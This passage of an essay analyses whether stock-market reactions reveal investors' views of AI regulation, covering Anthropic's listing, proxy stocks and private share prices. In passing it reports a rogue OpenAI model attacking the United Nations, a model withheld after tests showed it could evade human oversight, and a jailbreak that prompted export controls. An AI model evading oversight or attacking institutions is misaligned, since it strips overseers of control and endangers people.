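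A longer window would make Ives's explanation in particular harder to test. Meta's shares rose 11.4% on 21 September, after the bank Wells Fargo raised its price target for the company following the launch of Meta's AI assistant. Anyone measuring returns over the whole week could easily credit this follower's large gain to the call for a slowdown.

### Why the call was only partly an oversight action

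Amodei and Altman run companies and cannot impose regulation themselves, but their statements could affect share prices in two ways. Investors might expect the labs to slow down voluntarily, or they might think the warnings make a law more likely. Only the second effect bears on regulation.

The second effect may have been small. Trump played down the risks on Sunday, and wrote on Monday that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Suppose the weekend raised the chance of a legally binding slowdown from 5% to 8%, and that it would reduce chipmakers' value by 40%. The expected return would then be −1.2%, less than a quarter of the abnormal return on the chip index. The rest would have to come from a voluntary slowdown, Altman's postponement or something else.

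Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS didn't expect a massive slowdown either, but called the debate a significant new risk for chip companies, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

The episode is even less informative about audits and testing. Amodei's proposal included outside evaluators, but commentary on the sell-off was almost entirely about spending on chips and data centres. A law that required audits without slowing anyone down could affect share prices very differently.

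### Two actions by the government

President Trump's executive order on AI is closer to a proper test. The White House scrapped a draft in May after industry objected, and Trump privately signed a weaker version about two weeks later. According to Ehsan, the signed order sets up a voluntary process in which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The original proposal was for 90 days. The signed order states that it cannot be used to create mandatory licensing or approval before release.

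Ehsan argued that this removed a risk for companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 2 June, the day CNBC reported the order. That is weak evidence about AI developers, because a very small rise can produce a record and the index covers thousands of companies.

The predicted reaction is tiny in any case. If mandatory approval would cost a developer 3% of its value, and the news lowered the chance of it from 15% to 5%, the developer's shares should rise by 0.3%.

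It isn't even obvious that they should rise. An investor who thought the May cancellation was final would have seen the June order as a new burden, while one who still expected the 90-day version would have been relieved. CNBC's reporter called the order slightly weaker than expected, which suggests relief. The cancellation and the signing therefore aren't exact opposites, and a researcher who expected the market's reaction in June to reverse its reaction in May could misread both. Investors also couldn't yet trade shares in Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX on an exchange.

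SpaceX was trading by 29 September, when AI companies signed the voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but news from the previous day makes the market's reaction hard to isolate. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) attributed that Monday's losses to the war with Iran and an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests in which the model could evade human oversight, and Nvidia launched a platform for securing AI agents. Palo Alto Networks gained 4.6%, according to *PANW, CRWD, ZS Lead Nasdaq-100 Gains* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). An event window starting on the 28th would include all of this news, but one starting on the 29th would miss any earlier leaks about the Accord.

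Voluntary commitments can also raise share prices by making a law less likely. Suppose a strict law would cost a developer 10% of its value, and the Accord lowers the chance of that law from 30% to 25%. The lower chance is worth 0.5% of the developer's value, so if keeping the commitments costs 0.2%, the shares should rise by 0.3%. This could be regulatory capture, but of the kind that worried most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, in which industry gets rules that are too weak. It should also help challengers if the law would have covered them, whereas the kind of capture Sacks describes should hurt them.

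## What does Anthropic's share price reveal about oversight?

Until Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, investors could not buy a share whose value depended almost entirely on a frontier lab. According to the prospectus quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic earns "substantially all" of its revenue from AI. A rule that cut its profits by 5% should therefore lower its share price by about 5%.

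On 30 November, Anthropic's seventh trading day, Amodei announced that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January, and proposed binding rules for frontier labs. The event looked ideal for the test. The shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45, WPXI reported, adding about $200 billion to the company's value. Subtracting the Nasdaq Composite's 1.45% rise, the usual shortcut for a newly listed share, leaves an abnormal return of 14.4%.

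### Why the jump looks like evidence of capture

News of the delay should have lowered the price. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, so a late model probably means lost sales. If the shares rose anyway, investors may have thought that something else in the announcement, most obviously the proposed law, was worth more than the delay would cost.

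The law could also plausibly help Anthropic. The prospectus warned that Anthropic's safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors that don't adopt them. The law would force those competitors to adopt similar measures, at little extra cost to Anthropic, which already takes some of them voluntarily. The technology blog Tech Trenches makes a version of Sacks's fixed-cost argument, saying that a company that has just raised $81 billion can more easily afford government testing, an embedded evaluator and a wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next.

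CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) also attributed the rise in Anthropic's share price partly to the essay, reporting that Amodei's safety framework had eased some investors' worries about how carefully Anthropic develops its models. This explanation differs from Sacks's because it involves trust in Anthropic rather than protection from its rivals. The article also credited index funds, bank ratings and bargain hunters.

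### How unusual was a 15.9% rise?

The prices below for the first four days come from AskTraders' *Anthropic Stock Down Premarket After Closing Below $83 IPO Price*, and those for the next three come from its *Anthropic Shares Trade 32% Above $83 IPO Price*. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 4%* is the source for 1 December, and the figure is the last trade it reported, which is probably the close. The prices for the following two days come from MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*, and the price for 4 December comes from *Anthropic Aktie*, an analysis by the German site AktienCheck.

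| Date | Close | Change | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov | $97.17 | – | First day of trading |
| 20 Nov | $88.91 | −8.5% | Nasdaq Composite fell about 5% |
| 23 Nov | $87.64 | −1.4% | Nvidia rose 31% |
| 24 Nov | $81.91 | −6.5% | AI shares fell |
| 25 Nov | $82.79 | +1.1% | – |
| 27 Nov | $91.88 | +11.0% | AI shares began to recover |
| 30 Nov | $106.45 | +15.9% | Amodei's essay, index entry, encryption rumours |
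| 1 Dec | $110.76 | +4.0% | New analyst ratings |
| 2 Dec | $111.78 | +0.9% | – |
| 3 Dec | $121.04 | +8.3% | Audit deadlines, encryption warning |
| 4 Dec | $126.00 | +4.1% | Report of weak revenue at OpenAI |

Only five daily returns before 30 November can be used for comparison. The first day's 17% gain over the $83 offer price doesn't count, because Anthropic and its banks set that price. The five returns average −0.9%, with a standard deviation of 7.7%. The 15.9% rise was 2.2 standard deviations above that average, which seems to pass the usual cut-off of 1.96.

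But five days are too few to measure a share's noise reliably, and a proper test has to allow for that:

$$t = \frac{R - \bar{R}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}} = \frac{15.9 + 0.9}{7.7 \times \sqrt{1.2}} \approx 2.0$$

Here $R$ is the return on the day being tested, and $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the $n$ = 5 earlier returns. With so few observations, $t$ has to exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 5% level. A value of 2.0 would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Adding the four days after 30 November to the comparison lowers that probability to about 6%, which still isn't significant.

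Ranking the returns, as the single-firm method described earlier does, is even less conclusive, because if all six days were ordinary, each had a one-in-six chance of having the highest return. Anthropic won't have 40 daily returns until late January 2027, and several events unrelated to regulation will have affected the price by then.

Adjusting the earlier returns for the market might not reduce the noise. It would remove much of the fall on 20 November, when the Nasdaq Composite dropped by around 5%, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Fell About 20% From Its First Trade* (2026). But on 23 November Anthropic's shares fell while most other shares rose, so the adjustment would make that day's return look more unusual.

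Even a researcher who knew that the daily noise in the share price was 7.7% could detect only a one-day effect of about 15% or more, which was about $190 billion of Anthropic's market value. The listing solved the problem of diluted exposure to AI, but in these first weeks the noise was several times what one would expect from a large, established company.

### When the price rose during the day

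If the essay caused the rise, the price should have moved soon after investors read it. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) puts the opening price at $96.62, up 5.2%, so Nolan's figure probably comes from shortly after the open.

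| Time in New York | Price | Gain since Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. (open) | $96.62 | 5.2% |
| 12:50 p.m. | About $101.50 | 10.5% |
| 3:48 p.m. | $102 | 11.0% |
| 4:00 p.m. (close) | $106.45 | 15.9% |

*Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (finanzen.at, 2026) gives the midday figure, and *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (Reuters, 2026) gives the 3:48 p.m. figure. About a third of the day's gain came before the open, a little over a third between the open and midday, and nearly all the rest in roughly the last 15 minutes.

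Some of the gain before the open may also have been unrelated to the essay. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), published at 8:53 a.m., reported that the shares were already up more than 3% and linked the rise to an upcoming index change. A proper study would need the minute Amodei published the essay and prices from just before and after.

The late jump is the easiest part to explain. MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was due to add Anthropic to its main global indexes after that day's close. Funds that copy an index have to own what is in it, and they usually buy as close as possible to the closing price so that their returns match the index. In the same final minutes, the Philadelphia chip index went from a gain of 3.6% to one of 2.7%, so good news about AI in general probably didn't cause Anthropic's jump. (Nvidia did rise late in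 the day.)

The next morning's trading is also consistent with temporary buying by index funds. The shares fell as low as $101.40, slightly below their price before the late jump. They then recovered, the same day that Baird and several other firms published their first ratings of the company.

Index funds probably can't account for the whole day's rise. MSCI had announced the change ten days earlier, so other investors had time to buy shares and sell them to the funds at the close. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100 in July, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. A forced purchase pushes up the price only if it is larger than the market expected or if too few shares are for sale.

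### A small free float

According to *Anthropic Aktie*, outside investors could trade only about 1.2 billion of Anthropic's 13.7 billion shares in early December, a free float of 9%. The 980 million shares in the initial offering would make up about 5% of the roughly 18 billion shares that would exist if all options and convertible notes became shares.

At Friday's closing price, all the freely tradable shares were worth about $112 billion. The company's value then rose by about $200 billion in one day. People trading a small part of Anthropic set the price for all of it, including the shares of employees and early investors, most of whom couldn't sell yet. These employees and investors probably know the most about what testing and delays cost.

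A small float can also make the price depend on how many shares are available. Suppose investors with $150 billion to spend think a share is worth $110, everyone else thinks it is worth $90, and nobody can bet against it. The optimists can buy all 1.2 billion available shares, so the price is $110. If another 600 million shares become available, the optimists can't afford all 1.8 billion at that price. The price then falls towards $90, although nobody has changed their mind about Anthropic or learned anything about regulation.

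More shares will become available in stages. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the co-founders and largest holders for up to 365 days, with exceptions that free about 3.6 billion shares earlier. According to EconoTimes, up to 303 million shares could become eligible for sale on 15 December and up to another 303 million on 5 January. Each batch equals about a quarter of the free float. The holders don't have to sell, so investors know the dates but not how many shares will be sold.

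The calendar therefore complicates event studies. If Congress introduced a bill on 15 December, a two-day fall in Anthropic's shares might reflect the bill, the end of the selling restriction or both. The Nasdaq-100 entry on 21 December creates a similar problem, and EconoTimes expects FTSE Russell to add the shares to its global indexes at the same time.

Investors can also distort the benchmark by selling other AI shares to buy Anthropic, which lowers the benchmark and makes Anthropic's abnormal return look larger than it should. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*, the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.25% when Anthropic listed, and the economist Mohamed El-Erian attributed the fall to investors selling other shares to pay for the new ones.

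### Encryption rumours and recovering AI shares

The weekend before the essay appeared, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break encryption. Nolan reported that the company hadn't confirmed them and that some experts considered them overblown. Such a breakthrough could still raise Anthropic's value by suggesting its models were further ahead than investors thought.

Other companies' shares suggest that investors took the rumours seriously. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported that Coinbase fell 2.9% and Strategy fell 2.5%. Both businesses depend on cryptocurrencies and therefore on encryption. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reported that the cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike gained 10.1% and 8.3%. Cybersecurity shares had also jumped after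 Amodei's September essay, so their rise could fit either explanation, but it is harder to see why a proposal for AI legislation would hurt cryptocurrency companies.

Anthropic published its findings that night, describing a theoretical attack that experts said posed no immediate threat to systems in use. If the rumours alone had caused Monday's gain, the shares should have fallen on Tuesday, but they rose.

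AI shares were also recovering from a sell-off. The chip index gained 2.7% on 30 November and CoreWeave nearly 9%. Investors probably didn't think the proposed rules had made a legally binding slowdown much more likely, because chip shares had fallen sharply after September's calls for a slowdown and should have struggled again.

The returns of other large AI companies don't show a clear gain for frontier labs.

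- Alphabet rose 7.4%, but Xinhua linked the rise to praise from the investment bank Jefferies for its latest Gemini model. Alphabet also owns a large stake in Anthropic.
- SpaceX rose more than 3%, according to UA.News' *Alphabet shares lead Wall Street gains*, after reports that it was close to merging with Tesla.
- Nvidia rose 1.4% and Microsoft fell 1.2%, as AskTraders' *Nasdaq Gains on Monday but Wall Street Ends November Lower* reported.

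Many banks and research firms recommended the shares, but the timing makes their ratings a weaker explanation for the jump than they seem. Most of the ratings in MarketBeat's reports date from 19 to 25 November, before the jump, and others came out on 1 December, after it. A revenue forecast by the brokerage GF Securities may have mattered more. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists among Monday's headlines the brokerage's estimate that Anthropic's annualized revenue could approach $89 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October.

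### Was the delay news?

Investors may already have known the bad news about Anthropic's next model. The case for capture assumes that it was new to them and that they bought the shares anyway. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new frontier model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported the delay at the time, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported it again on the day of the listing.

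Tech Trenches treats the two announcements as describing the same delay. That is plausible, but the October disclosure was about preventing theft of the model, while Amodei also wanted to improve its alignment and gave a start date of January. If it was the same delay, the essay added only details, so the proposed law didn't have to outweigh much bad news.

A wholly new delay might not have cost much either. At a discount rate of 10%, a six-week delay to all of Anthropic's future profits would lower the company's value by about 1.1%. The company could lose more if customers left for a rival's newer model, but AskTraders reported that Ygal Arounian, an analyst at Wedbush, expected no big disruption. MarketBeat's automated summaries described the delay as neutral in the morning and negative by the end of the day, although the shares had risen further in between.

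### How much the law would have to be worth

The change in the probability of a law gives a further check. On the day of the essay, the proposed speed limit on AI that builds better AI had no bill text, sponsor or committee, as Tech Trenches pointed out. Suppose the essay nevertheless raised the law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. For the law to explain the whole 14.4% abnormal return, its full effect on Anthropic's value would have to be

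$$k = \frac{14.4\%}{0.05} = 288\%$$

If the essay had raised the chance of passage by 5 points, the law would have to nearly quadruple the value of a company already worth more than $1.2 trillion. If it had raised the chance by 20 points, which seems far too much for one blog post, the law would still have to add 72%. With the 5-point change, even the 5.2% gain at the open would require a law that doubled Anthropic's value.

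A more believable effect, such as a 10% gain or loss from the law, would have moved the shares by only 0.5%, too little to detect.

A loss is quite possible, because the law would restrict the strategy that Anthropic described to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Amodei's proposal would slow that work, but it would also slow rivals, so the net effect on Anthropic's profits could be positive or negative.

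The price rise on 30 November therefore gives almost no evidence about whether investors expected the rules to help or hurt Anthropic. It also gives little reason to change an earlier view of whether the rules would protect the company or restrain it.

### The rise on 3 December

Three days later the shares rose 8.3%, from $111.78 to $121.04. That day the White House said six companies, including Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The announcement was closer to a real oversight action than Amodei's essay because it came from the government and set a deadline.

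The rise wasn't unusual for Anthropic, which had already had three larger daily moves in its first two weeks. It was also far too big to be a plausible response to the deadlines. The companies had signed the underlying commitments in September, so the news was mainly about timing. Even if the auditors and safety teams cost Anthropic $1 billion a year permanently, that would lower its value by only about $10 billion, or 0.7%.

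The deadlines also couldn't protect Anthropic in the way Sacks fears, because they applied to six very large companies and imposed no costs on startups. Customers might still come to prefer audited models, but a deadline that applied equally to Google and OpenAI would give Anthropic little advantage over its main competitors.

*Anthropic Aktie* instead links the rise to the US National Security Agency's call for a faster switch to encryption that quantum computers can't break. According to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*, Anthropic had also joined other companies in urging businesses to adopt stronger encryption. The agency's warning helped Anthropic by making its own cryptography research look more important.

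The Nasdaq-100 announcement came after the close that evening. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) explains that new companies can now join after only 15 trading days, so investors could have predicted the decision from the index's published rules. Walter and Kurschat (2026), in *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100*, think Thursday's rise probably already reflected some of the expected buying. JPMorgan had estimated on 1 December that index funds would need to buy about $12.7 billion of the shares. *Anthropic Aktie* calculates that this is less than half of an average day's trading.

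Extending the event window to 4 December would not help, because it would add the market's response to the Nasdaq-100 announcement and to a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets. That report pushed down most AI shares, but Anthropic's recovered from an early fall and closed 4.1% higher.

A better test would compare Anthropic with the other companies covered by the deadlines. Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are also publicly traded, so a researcher could check whether all five stocks rose in the minutes after the White House announcement. If only Anthropic's did, its encryption research or its entry into the Nasdaq-100 would be a more likely cause than the audits.

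## How can firms without a share price be tested?

The White House's deadlines also applied to OpenAI, which has no listed shares, so a comparison of the five listed companies would leave out Anthropic's closest rival. Most smaller developers are private too. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) counted 1,246 companies worth more than $500 million that produce AI or the hardware and services behind it, and noted that most earlier research on individual AI producers had looked at listed US companies.

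These missing prices can make a rule that protects incumbents look less harmful to challengers than it is. Suppose a licensing rule raises the value of every incumbent by 2%, while ten listed challengers lose 1% each and 40 private challengers lose 12% each. The listed challengers lose less because a company big enough to list can usually afford a licence. The average challenger loses 9.8%, so the true gap between incumbents and challengers is 11.8 percentage points. A study of listed shares would find a gap of 3 points.

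The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If a rule mostly enriched OpenAI, share prices would not show the main winner's gain. If a rule discourages someone from founding a startup, no price exists that could reflect the loss.

### Owners' shares as proxies

A proxy stock is a listed share that stands in for a private company, usually because its issuer owns part of that company. If nothing else changes, the owner's return is

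$$r_{owner} = w \times r_{lab}$$

where $w$ is the value of the stake divided by the owner's market value. If a $4 trillion company holds $100 billion of a lab, $w$ is 2.5%, and a 10% fall in the lab's value lowers the owner's share price by 0.25%. With daily noise of 2%, the owner's shares move by more than that on about nine days in ten.

The owners' actual stakes are larger than that, but most are still too small. The last column below shows how far the lab's value would have to fall for the owner's one-day return to be significant, assuming daily noise of 5% for SoftBank and 2% for the others.

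| Owner | Lab | Value of stake | Share of owner's value | Effect of a 10% fall in the lab | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Anthropic | $149 billion | 4.3% | −0.4% | 92% |
| Amazon, shares only | Anthropic | $158 billion | 5.7% | −0.6% | 69% |
| Amazon, with convertible notes | Anthropic | $289 billion | 10.4% | −1.0% | 38% |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About $200 billion | About 7% | −0.7% | About 60% |
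| SoftBank | OpenAI | $110 billion | About 95% | −9.5% | 10% |

The Anthropic rows use its offer price of $83. The stakes and the owners' market values on 16 November come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the 4 December price of $126, the stakes would be worth about 50% more.

Amazon's exposure to Anthropic includes its convertible notes, even though it hasn't converted them. They convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Both prices are so far below the market price that the notes gain or lose almost as much value as the shares would. Counting only Amazon's 14.7% shareholding would understate its exposure by nearly half.

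The table's figures for Microsoft are rougher. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI’s 110B raise and says 'we’re still good'* reported that it then sat out OpenAI's $110 billion funding round. Sitting out would have diluted its stake to about 23%. The table also rounds Microsoft's own value to $3 trillion.

SoftBank is the exception. Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) reports that SoftBank's OpenAI stake had a fair value of $99.6 billion on 30 September, and that it invested another $10 billion in October. SoftBank had roughly 5.7 billion shares, so at the 24 November price of 3,166 yen its market value was about $115 billion.

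SoftBank's shares don't necessarily follow OpenAI almost one for one, because SoftBank also owns about 90% of the chip designer Arm, has large debts, and trades well below the value of its assets. In February, an analyst at the investment bank BTIG called SoftBank the only real way to invest directly in OpenAI on public markets, but estimated that OpenAI made up only 30% of its net assets, according to Business Standard's *SoftBank returns to profit in Q3 as OpenAI bet drives valuation boost*. On that estimate, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would lower SoftBank's shares by 3% if their discount to net assets stayed the same in percentage terms, or by closer to 9.5% if it stayed the same in dollars.

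SoftBank's shares are also very noisy. They rose 13.9% on the day of its quarterly results in November, before it had published them, and fell 14.5% on 20 November as technology shares dropped across Asia. A rule that slowed AI training would probably hurt Arm as well as OpenAI, so a fall in SoftBank's shares couldn't show how much of the damage was to OpenAI. SoftBank's fall in September is hard to interpret for the same reason. Its borrowing makes the link between its share price and OpenAI's value even less stable. A large fall in OpenAI's value could force SoftBank to post collateral or repay a $10 billion loan early, according to Observer.

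### What SpaceX's price can show about xAI

SpaceX owns all of xAI, but xAI is a small part of SpaceX's value. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of about $250 billion, and SpaceX itself was worth about $1.77 trillion at its June offer price, according to The Tech Portal. If xAI's value hadn't changed by June, it was about 14% of the company. A 10% fall in xAI's value would then lower SpaceX's share price by about 1.4%. With daily noise of 3% in SpaceX's share price, xAI would have to lose about 42% of its value for the reaction to be statistically significant.

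SpaceX also profits from one of xAI's rivals. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, citing SpaceX's prospectus, describes a contract under which Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Suppose the government takes Anthropic's best models off the market, some customers switch to xAI, and xAI's value rises by 10%. That adds 1.4% to SpaceX's value. If Anthropic then cancels the contract with $40 billion left to pay, half of which would have been profit for SpaceX, SpaceX loses about 1.1% of its value. Its shares rise by only 0.3% overall, so they barely reflect xAI's gain.

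A rule that restrained every lab would have the opposite problem, because SpaceX could lose in both businesses and xAI's loss would look larger than it was. SpaceX's price is most useful for measuring the effect of an action against xAI alone, and only if that effect is big.

### Rivals with a stake in each other

The other owners also do business with the labs or compete with them. Alongside Anthropic's listing, seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its non-voting shares. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They paid the same price as the public, and Google's purchase was part of an earlier commitment, according to the prospectus quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom,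 Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*.

Several of these companies have backed both labs. Windows Central lists Amazon and Nvidia among the investors in OpenAI's $110 billion round, and TSMC's board approved up to $500 million for each lab.

Cross-ownership can hide a competitor's gain. Suppose a rule lowers Anthropic's value by 10% and sends customers to Google's Gemini, which adds 0.5% to Alphabet's value. Alphabet loses 0.43% on its Anthropic stake, so its shares rise by less than 0.1%, and it looks as if the rule gave Anthropic's competitor nothing. Since November, researchers have been able to correct for this by subtracting the effect of the stake:

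$$r_{adjusted} = r_{owner} - w \times r_{lab} = 0.07\% - (0.043 \times -10\%) = 0.5\%$$

They can't do the same for OpenAI, because they would need its return on the day.

The private placement hardly matters to this calculation, though. Microsoft's $1 billion investment is about 0.03% of a $3 trillion company, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would lower Microsoft's by about 0.003%. Supply contracts matter far more. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. If a rule slowed Anthropic's growth, its suppliers would sell less, and the formula above doesn't correct for lost sales. To correct for them, a researcher would need to know how much each supplier earns from each lab.

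### Prices from private markets

Private companies' shares do change hands, and several kinds of price are available for the largest labs.

| Source of price | Who trades | How often | Transaction or estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary sale | Employees and early investors sell to funds and wealthy buyers through brokers | Irregularly | A transaction if the sale closes, but many quotes are only bids or offers |
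| Fund holding private shares | Mostly small investors | Every trading day, if listed | A transaction in the fund, whose holdings have only an estimated value |
| Token or perpetual future | Mostly cryptocurrency traders | Around the clock | A transaction in a contract that refers to an estimate |
| Funding round | The lab and large investors | Every few months | A transaction, at a price negotiated earlier |
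| Owner's accounts | Nobody | Quarterly | An estimate |

Secondary sales come closest to a share price, but they are slow. As OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's Warning to "Investors"* explains, a seller must first show the company a real offer, and the company then typically has 30 to 60 days to buy the shares itself on the same terms. A sale that closes in July may therefore be at a price agreed in May.

Scarcity also distorts these prices. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that brokers could find almost no one willing to sell Anthropic shares, which pushed up the price without any new information about the business. A month later, an urgent sale had the opposite effect when the investment fund Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount, with a 12-hour deadline, according to *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a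 20% discount* (Dina, 2026). Although that was a real transaction, a researcher who treated the discount as news about Anthropic would have wrongly recorded a sharp fall in the company's value.

Funds trade more often, but their prices can be almost unrelated to the value of what they own. Bloomberg's *Funds Pitching SpaceX Rush to Lure Retail Investors Before IPO* (2026) reported that one such fund's price reached about 30 times the value of its assets in March. At that price, an investor pays $3,000 for $100 of assets. If a lab makes up $20 of those assets and loses 10% of its value, the assets fall by $2, which is about 0.07% of what the investor paid.

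A perpetual future is a contract with no expiry date, in which buyers and sellers make regular payments to each other that pull its price towards a reference price. For a listed company, the reference is the share price. For a private lab, it may be someone's estimate or an average of the contract's own recent prices, in which case the price is partly tied to its own past values. Tokens usually represent a claim on a company that owns, or says it owns, some of the lab's shares. Anthropic warned in May that any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in it, is void without its board's approval, so a token's price also depends on whether the claim is valid. The main advantage of perpetual futures and tokens is that people can trade them at weekends, when governments and lab leaders have made several important announcements.

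Valuations from funding rounds and owners' accounts are the least useful for event studies. The German analysis *SoftBank Quartalszahlen* points out that SoftBank gave its OpenAI stake the same value in September as in March, although listed AI shares had been under pressure. An event study using these valuations would record a return of zero on every day in between. If listed AI shares fell by 5% after news of a rule, OpenAI would appear to have outperformed them by 5 percentage points, and the rule would appear to have favoured it.

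### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In February 2026, Axios reported that the Pentagon might label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was over a contract, not a safety rule, but it threatened Anthropic's sales, since the label would have required companies that wanted to do business with the military to cut ties with Anthropic.

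Amazon, which held a stake in Anthropic, was the obvious proxy for it. Amazon's shares slipped by 0.5% in overnight trading after reports of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Stock Pressured As Anthropic, Pentagon Debate Over Military AI Use*. They had already lost about 18% in eight sessions, partly because of Amazon's spending plans. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. If Amazon was entitled to 20% of Anthropic, counting the notes, and was itself worth $2 trillion, the stake made up 3.8% of Amazon's value. If the Pentagon news also caused the whole fall, Anthropic had lost about 13% of its value. But with daily noise of 2% in Amazon's share price, the 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's change in value runs from a loss of 116% to a gain of 90%.

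On Friday 27 February, President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military suppliers to remove them (CNA, *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'*). OpenAI agreed the same day to take over classified work. If both labs had been listed, this would have been an unusually good test, because the same government decision should have hurt one and helped its closest rival.

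Investors' actions are some evidence of what they expected. *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026), a Reuters report in The Japan News, described Anthropic's investors contacting people in the Trump administration and looking for ways to avoid a ban covering all Pentagon contractors. They presumably thought such a ban would be expensive. Yet Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Amazon has its own relationship with the government to protect, so this doesn't show that it expected Anthropic's loss to be small.

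By early April the private market seemed to have moved in Anthropic's favour. In *SpaceX is now targeting a 2 trillion IPO valuation*, Loizos quotes the broker Glen Anderson, who said the dispute had increased demand for Anthropic's shares by making the company a kind of hero. Another broker had buyers with $2 billion to spend on Anthropic shares, while about $600 million of OpenAI shares had found no buyers.

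The publicity plausibly helped, since Claude had also reached the top of Apple's App Store. But brokers benefit from excitement about the shares they sell. And Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly that spring, so demand might have risen even more without the dispute. The imbalance at least makes it unlikely that investors thought the Pentagon had crippled the company.

### The June access restrictions

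The export controls on Anthropic's models came late on Friday 12 June, after US markets closed. According to Masnick (2026), in *dario amodei*, the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and Amazon had alerted the government. Texas Guardian's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models* likewise reported that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy had raised security concerns with senior officials before the restrictions.

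Amazon's shares were therefore a particularly poor proxy for this event. Their price on Monday could have reflected a loss on the stake, lower cloud sales to Anthropic, or damage to the relationship between the companies. Even if the controls had cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the loss on the stake would have lowered Amazon's share price by only about 1%.

There seems to be no published secondary price from that Monday, only prices from weeks before and after. The size of the apparent reaction, and even its sign, depends on which earlier price a researcher chooses. Dina's July figure of $1.2 trillion is 24% above the $965 billion valuation in Anthropic's May funding round, and 20% above the secondary market's valuation of about $1 trillion in April. But it is 14% below the implied value of $1.4 trillion that OnlyCFO reported in May.

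None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. The first compares a negotiated funding round with brokers' quotes, and the other two may come from different brokers with different sellers. Investors may also have expected the government to lift the restrictions soon. At most, the figures show that people were still willing to pay very high prices for Anthropic's shares a month later.

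### Counting startups instead

When firms have no share price, researchers can test whether a rule reduces the number of startups or the money they raise. The best-studied example is the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the US before and after that date. They found that EU technology companies received fewer deals and less money in total, relative to American ones, after the law took effect.

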